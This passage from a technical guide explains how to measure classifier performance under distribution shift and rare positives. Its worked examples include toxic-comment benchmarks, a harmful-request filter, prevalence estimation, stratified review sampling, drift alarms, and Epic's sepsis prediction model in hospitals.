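| Benchmark and task | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
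| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, animals in camera-trap images | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images.

Salaudeen and colleagues have a good answer to part of the objection that anyone who searches thousands of examples for a negative correlation will find one. They chose each subset with one set of models and measured the correlation on others, so the negative correlations don't come from quirks of the models used in the search. The correlations were weaker but still negative when the two sets of models came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full data. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so general difficulty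 or bad labels can't explain the negative ones.

However, testing new models on the same images doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for new images of the same kind. A correlation measures only how consistently accuracy falls as models improve, not by how much, so a subset on which accuracy slipped from 71% to 70% could have a correlation close to −1. The shares in the table therefore indicate how much of a benchmark can run against the overall trend, but they don't estimate how many patients a better model would harm.

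It is also hard to say what most of the subsets have in common, because most of the data sets other than the chest X-rays have no clinical records, and descriptions written by language models were unreliable. The chest X-rays do have records, and 68% of the selected images were marked for a category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% of the full set. The share with no finding was almost the same in both, at 39% and 38%, so checking prevalence would not have revealed this difference.

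Vision-language models that had no training on the task did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because both test sets might be new to those models, or both might have been in their training data.

Many benchmarks may be poor tests of whether a model relies on shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a distribution shift exposes that reliance and concludes that most leading out-of-distribution data sets probably don't meet them.

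### Worst-group accuracy on toxic comments

When the groups are known, an evaluator can report the score for the worst one. CivilComments, a dataset in the WILDS collection, contains online comments labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups, each of which pairs one of eight identities with a toxic or non-toxic label.

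Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined the predictions of eight language models on this data set and compared ways of weighting the models:

| How the weights were chosen | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| Lowest error on the worst group | 70.6% | 57.7% |
| The researchers' own method | 72.1% | 59.7% |

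Better weighting raised both overall and worst-group accuracy by a few points but barely narrowed the gap between them, which is 12 to 14 points in every row.

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports that one classifier did worst on non-toxic comments that mention a Black identity. It classified only 44.0% of them correctly and flagged the other 56% as toxic. For non-toxic comments that mention a Muslim identity, it was right on 60.1%. A forum that used this classifier to delete comments would remove a large share of the harmless ones that mention these groups, and the classifier's overall accuracy would barely reflect these errors if such comments were a small part of the traffic.

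Because these groups are split by label, each group's accuracy is either a true positive rate or a true negative rate. A classifier that flags nothing therefore has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. But like the G-mean, worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, so a high value doesn't guarantee acceptable precision.

### Rebalancing the training data by group

Developers can also change the shares of the groups in the training data. In Waterbirds, a standard test for this, most pictures of waterbirds have a water background and most pictures of landbirds have a land background. A model can classify most of the training pictures correctly from the background alone, but it then fails on waterbirds over land. Balancing the four combinations of bird and background makes the background useless for telling the birds apart.

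Balancing only the classes would leave the spurious cue just as useful to the model. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) makes this point about Waterbirds and CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces. It contrasts them with CivilComments, where balancing the two classes is particularly effective because toxic comments are rarer than non-toxic ones for every identity. Part of that gain may come from the threshold effect described earlier, because a model that flags more comments finds more toxic ones in every group. Moving one threshold can't fix Waterbirds, since flagging more pictures as waterbirds would also raise the errors on landbirds over water.

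Class balancing often has little effect on average accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared class-balancing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. Copying rare cases or giving them more weight changed average accuracy much less than worst-group accuracy. Dropping cases from the larger class lowered the average because it left too little training data. According to the paper, some methods that target the worst group also reduce average accuracy.

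Whether developers count this as a loss depends on the weights they use for the average. Suppose rebalancing changed the classifier's accuracies from 98% and 70% to the rival's 94% and 90%. Overall accuracy would fall by 1.6 points in a 90:10 mix and rise by 8 points in a 50:50 mix.

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many unbalanced mixes of training data did about as well as the exactly balanced one, and some did better. For each of four data sets, they trained models on 343 mixes of four groups. They measured adjusted accuracy, the plain average of the group accuracies, which equals overall accuracy when all groups are the same size. They also derived which group's share to change first, based on how easily a model can distinguish between classes and between other attributes, such as backgrounds.

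On one skewed version of Waterbirds, copying cases until the groups were balanced did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 0.376 before and 0.366 after. Copying cases to reach the mix that Pan and colleagues recommend raised it to 0.541, and dropping cases to reach that mix raised it to 0.848. For dropping cases to reach exact balance, they report a worst-group accuracy of 0.837 and an adjusted accuracy of 0.777. At least one of these two figures must be wrong, because adjusted accuracy is an average of the group accuracies and can't be lower than the worst of them, so it is unclear how much their mix improves on exact balance when developers drop cases.

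### Small groups and unknown groups

A large test set can still contain very few cases from the groups that matter. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses a version of CivilComments with 20,000 test comments, of which 18,217 mention no identity. Only 146 are in the Black identity group and 83 in the Jewish identity group, and the paper leaves out groups with fewer than 50. If a classifier were right on 66 of those 83 comments, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 70% to 87%. The same accuracy on the 18,217 comments would have a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points.

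Picking the worst of many small groups also exaggerates how badly the classifier does on that group. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in each of 16 separate groups and the test has 100 cases from each. By chance alone, the lowest group score will be about 73% on average. An evaluator who finds a low-scoring group by looking through the results should confirm the finding on new cases.

Evaluators also can't break a score down by groups they don't know about. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers on broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", with some subtypes of each left out, then tested the classifiers on the missing subtypes. One classifier, a ResNet-50, was right on 91.0% of images from familiar subtypes and 60.7% from new ones. Its average confidence fell much less, from 93.4% to 82.3%. Accuracy fell by 29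 to 40 points across three of the four groups of benchmarks, and by 7 to 13 points on the fourth, which uses species from a large nature database.

Su and colleagues also blurred or otherwise degraded the familiar images until accuracy fell as much as it had for new subtypes. Confidence then dropped by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for new subtypes. Developers who watch for falling confidence may therefore notice a faulty camera sooner than an unfamiliar kind of animal. Recalibrating on familiar subtypes reduced the problem but did not remove it.

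Clustering can find possible groups when nobody has labelled them. Kim and colleagues clustered cases by TabPFN's internal representations and used the clusters as stand-ins for groups during training, which raised worst-group accuracy. But clustering can only find groups that are in the data, so it would not have helped with the missing subtypes.

### What a gap between groups means

A lower score on one group doesn't necessarily mean that the model is at fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose data differ. Suppose a model outputs each patient's true risk, given the available inputs. In one group, every patient has a risk of either 1% or 99%, and in the other, either 40% or 60%. With a threshold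 of 50%, accuracy is 99% in the first group and 60% in the second, and no model with the same inputs could do better.

The way groups differ determines which measures stay constant across them. If they differ only in prevalence, and the model doesn't use group membership, the true and false positive rates are equal across groups but precision generally isn't. If the groups differ in their inputs, but the same inputs imply the same risk in both, the best model is calibrated in both groups but its error rates usually differ. Requiring equal error rates in this second case would mean choosing a worse model.

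Pfohl and colleagues recommend also comparing the groups' scores after reweighting one group's cases so that its mix of inputs matches the other's. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of short requests and 65% of long ones, whichever group sends them. Group A's requests are 80% short and group B's are 30% short, so accuracy is 89% for A and 74% for B. Reweighting A's requests to 30% short lowers A's accuracy to 74%, so request length explains the entire gap.

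This comparison needs data that represent the population. If an earlier filter decided which requests people labelled, and it missed more harmful requests from one group than from another, both the plain and the weighted comparison could be wrong. Pfohl and colleagues show that when data are selected this way, neither comparison is reliable without explicit assumptions about the selection.

Explaining a gap also doesn't remove its effects. Perhaps security professionals' requests resemble attacks so closely that no filter that uses only the text of a request could do much better than a 20% false positive rate. The customer whose users are 60% security professionals would still face a false positive rate of 12%. The cause of the gap is irrelevant to a forecast of performance, but it matters when the developers decide what to fix. If the text lacks the necessary information, more training won't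 help, but knowing who sent the request might.

### Choosing groups, sizing them and reporting several mixes

The most useful groups are those whose shares are likely to change between testing and deployment, and whose error rates are likely to differ. For the filter, these could include the user's profession, the language of the request and the data set that a test request came from. The developers also need a way to estimate each group's share in the new population, such as customer records or a labelled sample. They should list the groups before they see any scores.

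The developers must next decide how many cases to test from each group. Estimating a rate p to within d at 95% confidence takes about 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d² cases per group. For a false positive rate near 20% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is about 680 benign requests. If a group makes up 1% of benign requests, a random sample would need about 68,000 of them to include that many from the group. The developers should therefore sample the group separately and give it its real weight when calculating the overall score.

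If the groups are sampled separately, the variance of the overall false positive rate is

Σ w_g² × p_g(1 − p_g) / n_g

where p_g is the rate in group g and n_g is the number of benign cases tested from it. Suppose that the developers can afford 6,000 benign requests. A sample in natural proportions has 5,940 from ordinary users and 60 from security professionals. The alternative is 5,000 and 1,000. The table compares the margins, which are approximate because the test would produce only five or six false alarms from ordinary users. Precision assumes 95% recall in both groups and 1 harmful request in 1,000.

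| Professionals' share of benign requests | False positive rate | Margin with 60 professional requests | Margin with 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | ±0.13 points | ±0.09 points | 24% |
| 10% | 2.1% | ±1.0 points | ±0.3 points | 4.4% |
| 60% | 12.0% | ±6.1 points | ±1.5 points | 0.8% |

Sampling more professionals improves the estimate even for the original traffic, where they send only 1% of benign requests, because their false positive rate is much more variable.

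The published result should include the rates and counts for each group, so that a customer with a different mix can redo the calculation. The developers can also state which mixes are acceptable. For the false positive rate to stay at or below 1%, professionals can send at most 4.5% of the benign requests, since 0.955 × 0.1% + 0.045 × 20% is about 1%. A customer that doesn't know its mix can still expect a rate between 0.1% and 20%, if all its users belong to these two groups and the rate within each group stays the same.

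## Measuring a deployed classifier when positives are rare

Once a classifier is in use, nobody knows the true class of most of the cases it processes. The developers still know the flag rate, the share of cases that the classifier flags, because the system logs every flag. They can measure precision by having people review a sample of flagged cases, but to measure recall, people also have to search the unflagged cases, where positives are so scarce that most samples contain none.

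In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter flags 20,930, a flag rate of 2.093%, and 950 of those flags are correct. The other 979,070 requests pass through, including 50 harmful ones. From the logs alone, the developers can see only the flag rate.

### What random samples can show

Precision takes little work to measure. If the developers review 2,000 randomly chosen flagged requests, they should find about 91 harmful ones, for a precision of 4.5% with a 95% interval of 3.6% to 5.5%. The same review gives the false positive rate in use, because almost every request is benign. That rate is between 1.98% and 2.02%, a much narrower range than the 1.3% to 3.1% from the balanced test.

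For recall, the developers need a sample from each side of the threshold. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, a 2012 paper on document search, sets out the usual method, which is to estimate how many positives each side contains and then compute

recall = flagged positives / (flagged positives + unflagged positives)

If the developers review 5,000 random unflagged requests, there is a 77% chance that they find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, that result still allows about 590 missed harmful requests, so recall could be as low as 62%, although it is really 95%. If the sample contains one harmful request, the estimate becomes 196 misses and a recall of 83%. The possible recall estimates are 100%, 83%, 71% and so on, none of which is close to the true 95%.

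Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many randomly sampled cases must be labeled to estimate a share to within 20% of its value. Estimating a share of 5.9% takes 1,532 labels, and estimating a share of 0.1% takes 95,941. For 50 misses among 979,070 requests, the same formula gives about 1.9 million labels, which is more than the number of requests because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of cases.

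Wei and colleagues' paper responds to a European Union law that requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation. They argue that regulators should interpret this phrase to mean precision and recall. To show why, they built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on CivilComments. Its accuracy was almost 95%, but it found only 33% of the toxic comments.

### Sampling by score

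To find more misses, developers can use stratified sampling. They divide the unflagged requests into groups by score and review a larger share of the requests in higher-scoring groups, where misses are more likely. They then weight each reviewed request by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that oversampling high scores doesn't bias the estimate. For example, a request with a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts as five requests.

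Suppose a second model scores the unflagged requests and puts 45 of the 50 misses in its top 20,000.

| Group | Requests | Harmful | Reviewed | Weight | Harmful requests expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 20,000 | 45 | 4,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Low scores | 959,070 | 5 | 1,000 | 959 | 0.005 |

The developers would typically find nine harmful requests and estimate 45 misses, with an interval of about 21 to 85. If the low-score group contained no misses, the interval for recall would be 92% to 98%, compared with 62% to 100% from reviewing 5,000 random requests.

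But the sample doesn't show that the low-score group is free of misses. Finding none in 1,000 reviews is consistent with as many as about 2,900 misses in the group, and ruling out more than 50 would take about 57,500 reviews. The developers can therefore rely on the narrow interval only if they trust the second model's scores. A new kind of attack that both models miss would fall in the low-score group. The 1,000 reviews also have a 0.5% chance of including one of the group's five misses, which would count as 959 misses and push the estimated recall below 50%. The method is right on average over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample can be badly wrong.

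The savings are more dependable when positives are less rare. Wei and colleagues tested several designs on CivilComments, where 4.1% of the comments that passed the keyword filter were toxic. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend forming groups of equal size, reviewing a pilot sample from each, and then using the remaining reviews mainly on large groups and those with the most mixed labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated reviews of 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

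The weights are essential. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) repeatedly drew stratified samples from a population with known labels. Weighted estimates of the two rates generally reflected performance in that population better than unweighted ones, especially at commonly used thresholds.

Wei and colleagues also applied their method to personal attacks on six Reddit forums, reviewing 400 visible comments from each. They counted every comment that moderators had removed as a correct removal, so their recall figures are upper limits. These ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. The published interval for r/legaladvice, 81% to 86%, is too narrow. The reported share of attacks corresponds to six of the 400 comments, which were drawn equally from eight score groups. Even in the most favourable case, where all six came from one group, the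 paper's variance formula would give an interval of about 74% to 95%.

### How Pinterest and OpenAI estimate rare harms

Pinterest has published its method in unusual detail. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, measure the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to

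number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled items, and the system weights each label by the inverse of the item's selection probability. The system uses the risk scores from Pinterest's enforcement models only for sampling, so changing the enforcement threshold doesn't change the estimate.

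Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. Making the score less informative left the estimates unbiased but widened the intervals by 27% to 63%.

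The language model cut the cost of labelling by about 95%, but its false positives distort the estimate more when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable content as violating, about half of the measured violations are false. Missing a tenth of the violations, by comparison, lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and people check a random part of the daily sample.

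With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from week to week. If it raises an alert, the team relabels the same items, and policy experts check the violations that most influence the estimate before anyone treats the change as real. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures and the labeller's error rates for each policy confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much of the measured prevalence is labelling error.

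OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) estimates how often a new model will misbehave by replaying past conversations with it and grading its responses. Misbehaviour is as rare as the positives a classifier looks for, although its rate is a different quantity from the classifier's recall. The researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, then compared them with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around ten times that. They don't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

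OpenAI based its comparison figures on at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. The factor of 1.5 measures how well the simulation forecasts these figures. If the grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast and measured rates can agree and both be wrong.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A team that knows its classifier's error rates can estimate prevalence without labelling any new cases. The flag rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

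flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the filter, this is (0.02093 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.001, the correct prevalence of 0.1%.

Suppose the false positive rate in use is 2.1%, but the developers still assume 2%. The flag rate is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.021 = 2.193%, and the formula gives an estimated prevalence of 0.00193 / 0.93 = 0.21%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate has doubled the estimate. If the real rate is 1.9%, the flag rate is 1.993% and the estimated prevalence is slightly negative.

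*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) splits the variance of this estimate into parts from the estimated true positive rate, the estimated false positive rate and the sample that supplies the flag rate. With a million requests, the sample adds very little variance, but the estimated false positive rate adds a lot. The balanced test is consistent with false positive rates from 1.3% to 3.1%, so prevalence could be anything from zero to about 0.85%. Estimating the false positive rate to within 0.01 points would take about 7.5 million labelled benign requests.

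The correction works much better when positives are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, corrected an observed rate of 26.1% to 26.5%. Changing the assumed false positive rate by 0.1 points would change the corrected rate by only about 0.1 points.

The interval should still account for uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers formed intervals by redrawing both the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times and applying the formula each time. They set the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below the false positive rate of 3.2%.

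A very low flag rate doesn't show that positives are absent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checks conversations between customers and transaction agents. The model detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one batch it flagged nothing. If a classifier never flags anything, no correction can recover the true rate from its output.

For rare positives, it is safer to work within the flagged cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancies in police crash reports, where the prevalence is near 1 in 1,000. It applied the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out, 78% of which were true cases. The filter's developers can do something similar with the flagged requests they have reviewed:

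π = flag rate × precision / TPR

The review of 2,000 flagged requests gives a prevalence between 0.08% and 0.12%. This estimate doesn't depend on the false positive rate from the test, but it assumes that recall in use is still 95%.

### Label-shift estimators and their shared assumption

Lipton and colleagues extend the correction to any number of classes. For test cases of each true class, they record how often the classifier predicts each class. They then find the class proportions that would produce the mix of predictions seen in use. With two classes, this is Rogan and Gladen's formula. The classifier doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it must flag positives and negatives at different rates.

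Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed an iterative method in 2002 that uses predicted probabilities instead of flags. It starts with the training prevalence as its estimate and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply the odds of every prediction by the ratio of the estimated prevalence odds to the training prevalence odds.
2. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate of prevalence.

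The method stops when the estimate stops changing. It uses more of the scores' information than a single flag does, but it needs probabilities calibrated at the training prevalence.

Both methods assume pure label shift. An evaluator can seldom tell from a single flag rate that this assumption has failed, because some prevalence usually fits that rate. A check is to estimate prevalence at two thresholds, since under label shift the estimates should agree, apart from sampling error. The filter's strict threshold has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose new benign traffic raises the false positive rate to 2.1% at the original threshold but leaves it unchanged at the strict one. The estimated prevalence is then 0.21% at the original threshold and 0.1% at the strict one.

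Under label shift, the whole distribution of scores should also be a mixture of the harmful and benign distributions from the test. If no mixture fits, the label shift assumption is wrong. A good fit is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because if a new customer sends benign requests that score exactly like harmful ones, the scores will still fit perfectly and both methods will falsely show a rise in harmful requests.

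### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data. Average Thresholded Confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. It then predicts that accuracy on new data will equal the share of new cases above the threshold. Another method uses how often separately trained models agree.

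No such method can work for every kind of shift, because concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by their real accuracy, and counted a rank correlation above 0.7 as effective.

| Data set | Kind of shift | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
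| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption of images | 9 |
| NICO++ | Image backgrounds | 9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | New data collection | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Worst subgroup | 1 |
| CheXpert | Worst subgroup | 1 |
| CelebA | Worst subgroup | 0 |

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on corrupted images, where the methods do well. The methods often failed on subgroups for which a shortcut learned by the model doesn't work. For example, models trained on CelebA learn to associate blond hair with women, and then confidently misclassify blond men. The methods did much better on subsets of another data set with no such shortcut, which suggests that misplaced confidence causes the failures. On CivilComments, correlations ranged from 0.82 for the agreement method to −0.85 for a method based on how well the model's features separate the classes.

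Even a perfect ranking of models would be of little use to the filter's developers, who need to know one classifier's recall. Accuracy hardly depends on recall when positives are rare. If the filter caught no harmful requests but treated benign ones as before, its accuracy would fall from 98.0% to 97.9%.

### Alarms for drift

A drift alarm compares a classifier's recent scores with a reference sample. It often uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested KS alarms on four classifiers that screen language model prompts.

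Each test stream began with 500 benign prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind, mostly harmful. The alarm went off in all 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, it went off only after the switch and stayed silent on a matching stream with no switch. With a window of 100 prompts, it took about 40 prompts on average to go off. Detecting this switch is much easier than detecting a change in real traffic, because the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100%.

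Leong then built a mixture of benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. On this mixture, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on the mixed prompts brought it down to 2.6%. Before the test, Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so ordinary traffic might differ from the reference even more. This result comes from one classifier and an artificial mixture, but developers should still set alarm thresholds on representative traffic.

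In a simulation, the KS alarm detected a change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the traffic changed. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% of the traffic to change, but took about 930 prompts to detect it. Two runs gave conflicting results on whether mixed traffic would cause too many false alarms in CUSUM. These results don't suggest that short windows of scores could detect a rise in harmful requests from 0.1% to 0.2%.

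The filter's flag rate over a million requests is more sensitive. If requests are independent, its standard error is about 0.014 percentage points, and a doubling of harmful requests adds 0.093 points. But a rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 2.1% adds slightly more (0.1 points), so developers can't tell from the flag rate alone which has happened. They can tell by reviewing 2,000 flagged requests, because precision would be about 8.7% if harmful requests had doubled and 4.3% if the false positive rate had risen. In real traffic, daily patterns and heavy users make the flag rate vary more than it would if requests were independent.

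### Labels that depend on the flag

Many organisations check only what their classifier flags, which creates verification bias and can make the classifier look perfect. If the filter's developers label only flagged requests, they know only about the 950 harmful requests it caught, so its apparent recall is 100%. If users report ten of the 50 it missed, apparent recall only falls to 99%. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, so reports are a poor substitute for a random sample.

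The same bias favours the current filter over a replacement. Suppose a replacement catches 900 of those 950 requests and all 50 that the current filter missed. Both have a recall of 95%, but on the labelled requests the replacement scores 94.7% and the current filter 100%. Training a new filter on these labels would also leave out all the harmful requests that the current one missed.

Inverse-probability weights correct verification bias if every request has a known, nonzero chance of review. They can't correct it if unflagged requests are never reviewed, because there are no reviewed unflagged requests to weight.

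Reviewers who see the flag may also be influenced by it. Suppose they trust the filter enough to wrongly confirm 5% of the benign requests it flags. Measured precision would be 9.3%, about twice the true value. If they also missed half of the harmful requests that the filter didn't flag, estimated recall would rise to about 99%. These error rates are invented, and the real effect would depend on the reviewers and their instructions.

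Mistakes in the other direction matter more for recall. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of benign unflagged requests as harmful, they add about 980 false misses to the 50 real ones, and estimated recall falls to 48%. A second reviewer should check every apparent miss before it enters the estimate.

### A measurement plan

For each million requests, the filter's developers could proceed as follows:

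1. Log every request's score, flag, filter version and probability of review. Without the probability, nobody can weight the labels correctly later.
2. Review 2,000 random flagged requests. These give precision to within about one percentage point and the false positive rate in use to within 0.02 points.
3. Have people review 4,000 of the 20,000 unflagged requests that a second model scores highest. Have a language model label 60,000 random requests from the rest, and have people check everything it marks as harmful. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would send them about 60 benign requests.
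4. Put flagged and unflagged requests in one queue, and hide the flag and the score. Add known harmful requests of many kinds to measure how many the reviewers and the language model miss.
5. Calculate recall from the weighted counts, and report its lower limit. If the language model finds 90% of harmful requests and its sample turns up none, the low-score group could still contain about 53 misses. With up to 85 in the high-score group, recall is at least about 87%, or 85% after allowing for uncertainty in the number of correct flags.
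6. Set an alarm on the flag rate, using several weeks of ordinary traffic to choose its threshold. When it goes off, review a new sample of flagged requests before changing the filter or announcing a rise in harmful use.
7. Repeat the search of unflagged requests after any change to the filter, the policy or the customer base. Between changes, pool the samples from successive weeks to narrow the interval, and check that the weekly results are consistent with each other.

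## What happened to classifiers deployed in hospitals, schools and security

Outsiders seldom get the logs they need to measure how well a deployed classifier performs. Hospitals are an exception, because their patient records show who turned out to be ill. The best-documented gap between a published score and performance in use comes from a hospital alert.

### Epic's sepsis alerts at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's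 Sepsis Prediction Model*.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published what it described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. It also reports that at a threshold within Epic's suggested range, recall was 33%, the false positive rate was 17% and precision was 12%.

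Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%, and the model raised alerts in 18%, or roughly 6,900. About 840 of the hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis. Another 1,700 or so patients developed sepsis without an alert.

Low prevalence helps explain the 12% precision, but it can't explain the gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic labeled sepsis. He explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use. It also removed scores from patients whose first alert came after a clinician had acted.

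The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, and a test that counts the raised score credits the model with the doctor's diagnosis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two other studies of the first version that fit this explanation. One defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. In the other, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

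The mix of patients at each hospital probably contributed too. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning needed before use. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as adding that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold argument is weak because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also push recall below 33%, and it would leave AUROC unchanged. Identifying those 183 patients would be a real benefit, but it would take about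 38 alerts for each one. The tuning argument is stronger, because the next version relied on local training and did better.

### The revised model held up, with many false alarms

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

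| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, which this time was a fair prediction of the model's AUROC in hospitals. However, hospitals could infer little about precision from that figure. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With MetroHealth's error rates and Oregon's prevalence, about half of the alerts would have been correct.

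The 60% recall also leaves out some of the patients who fell ill earliest. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower recall there to 42%.

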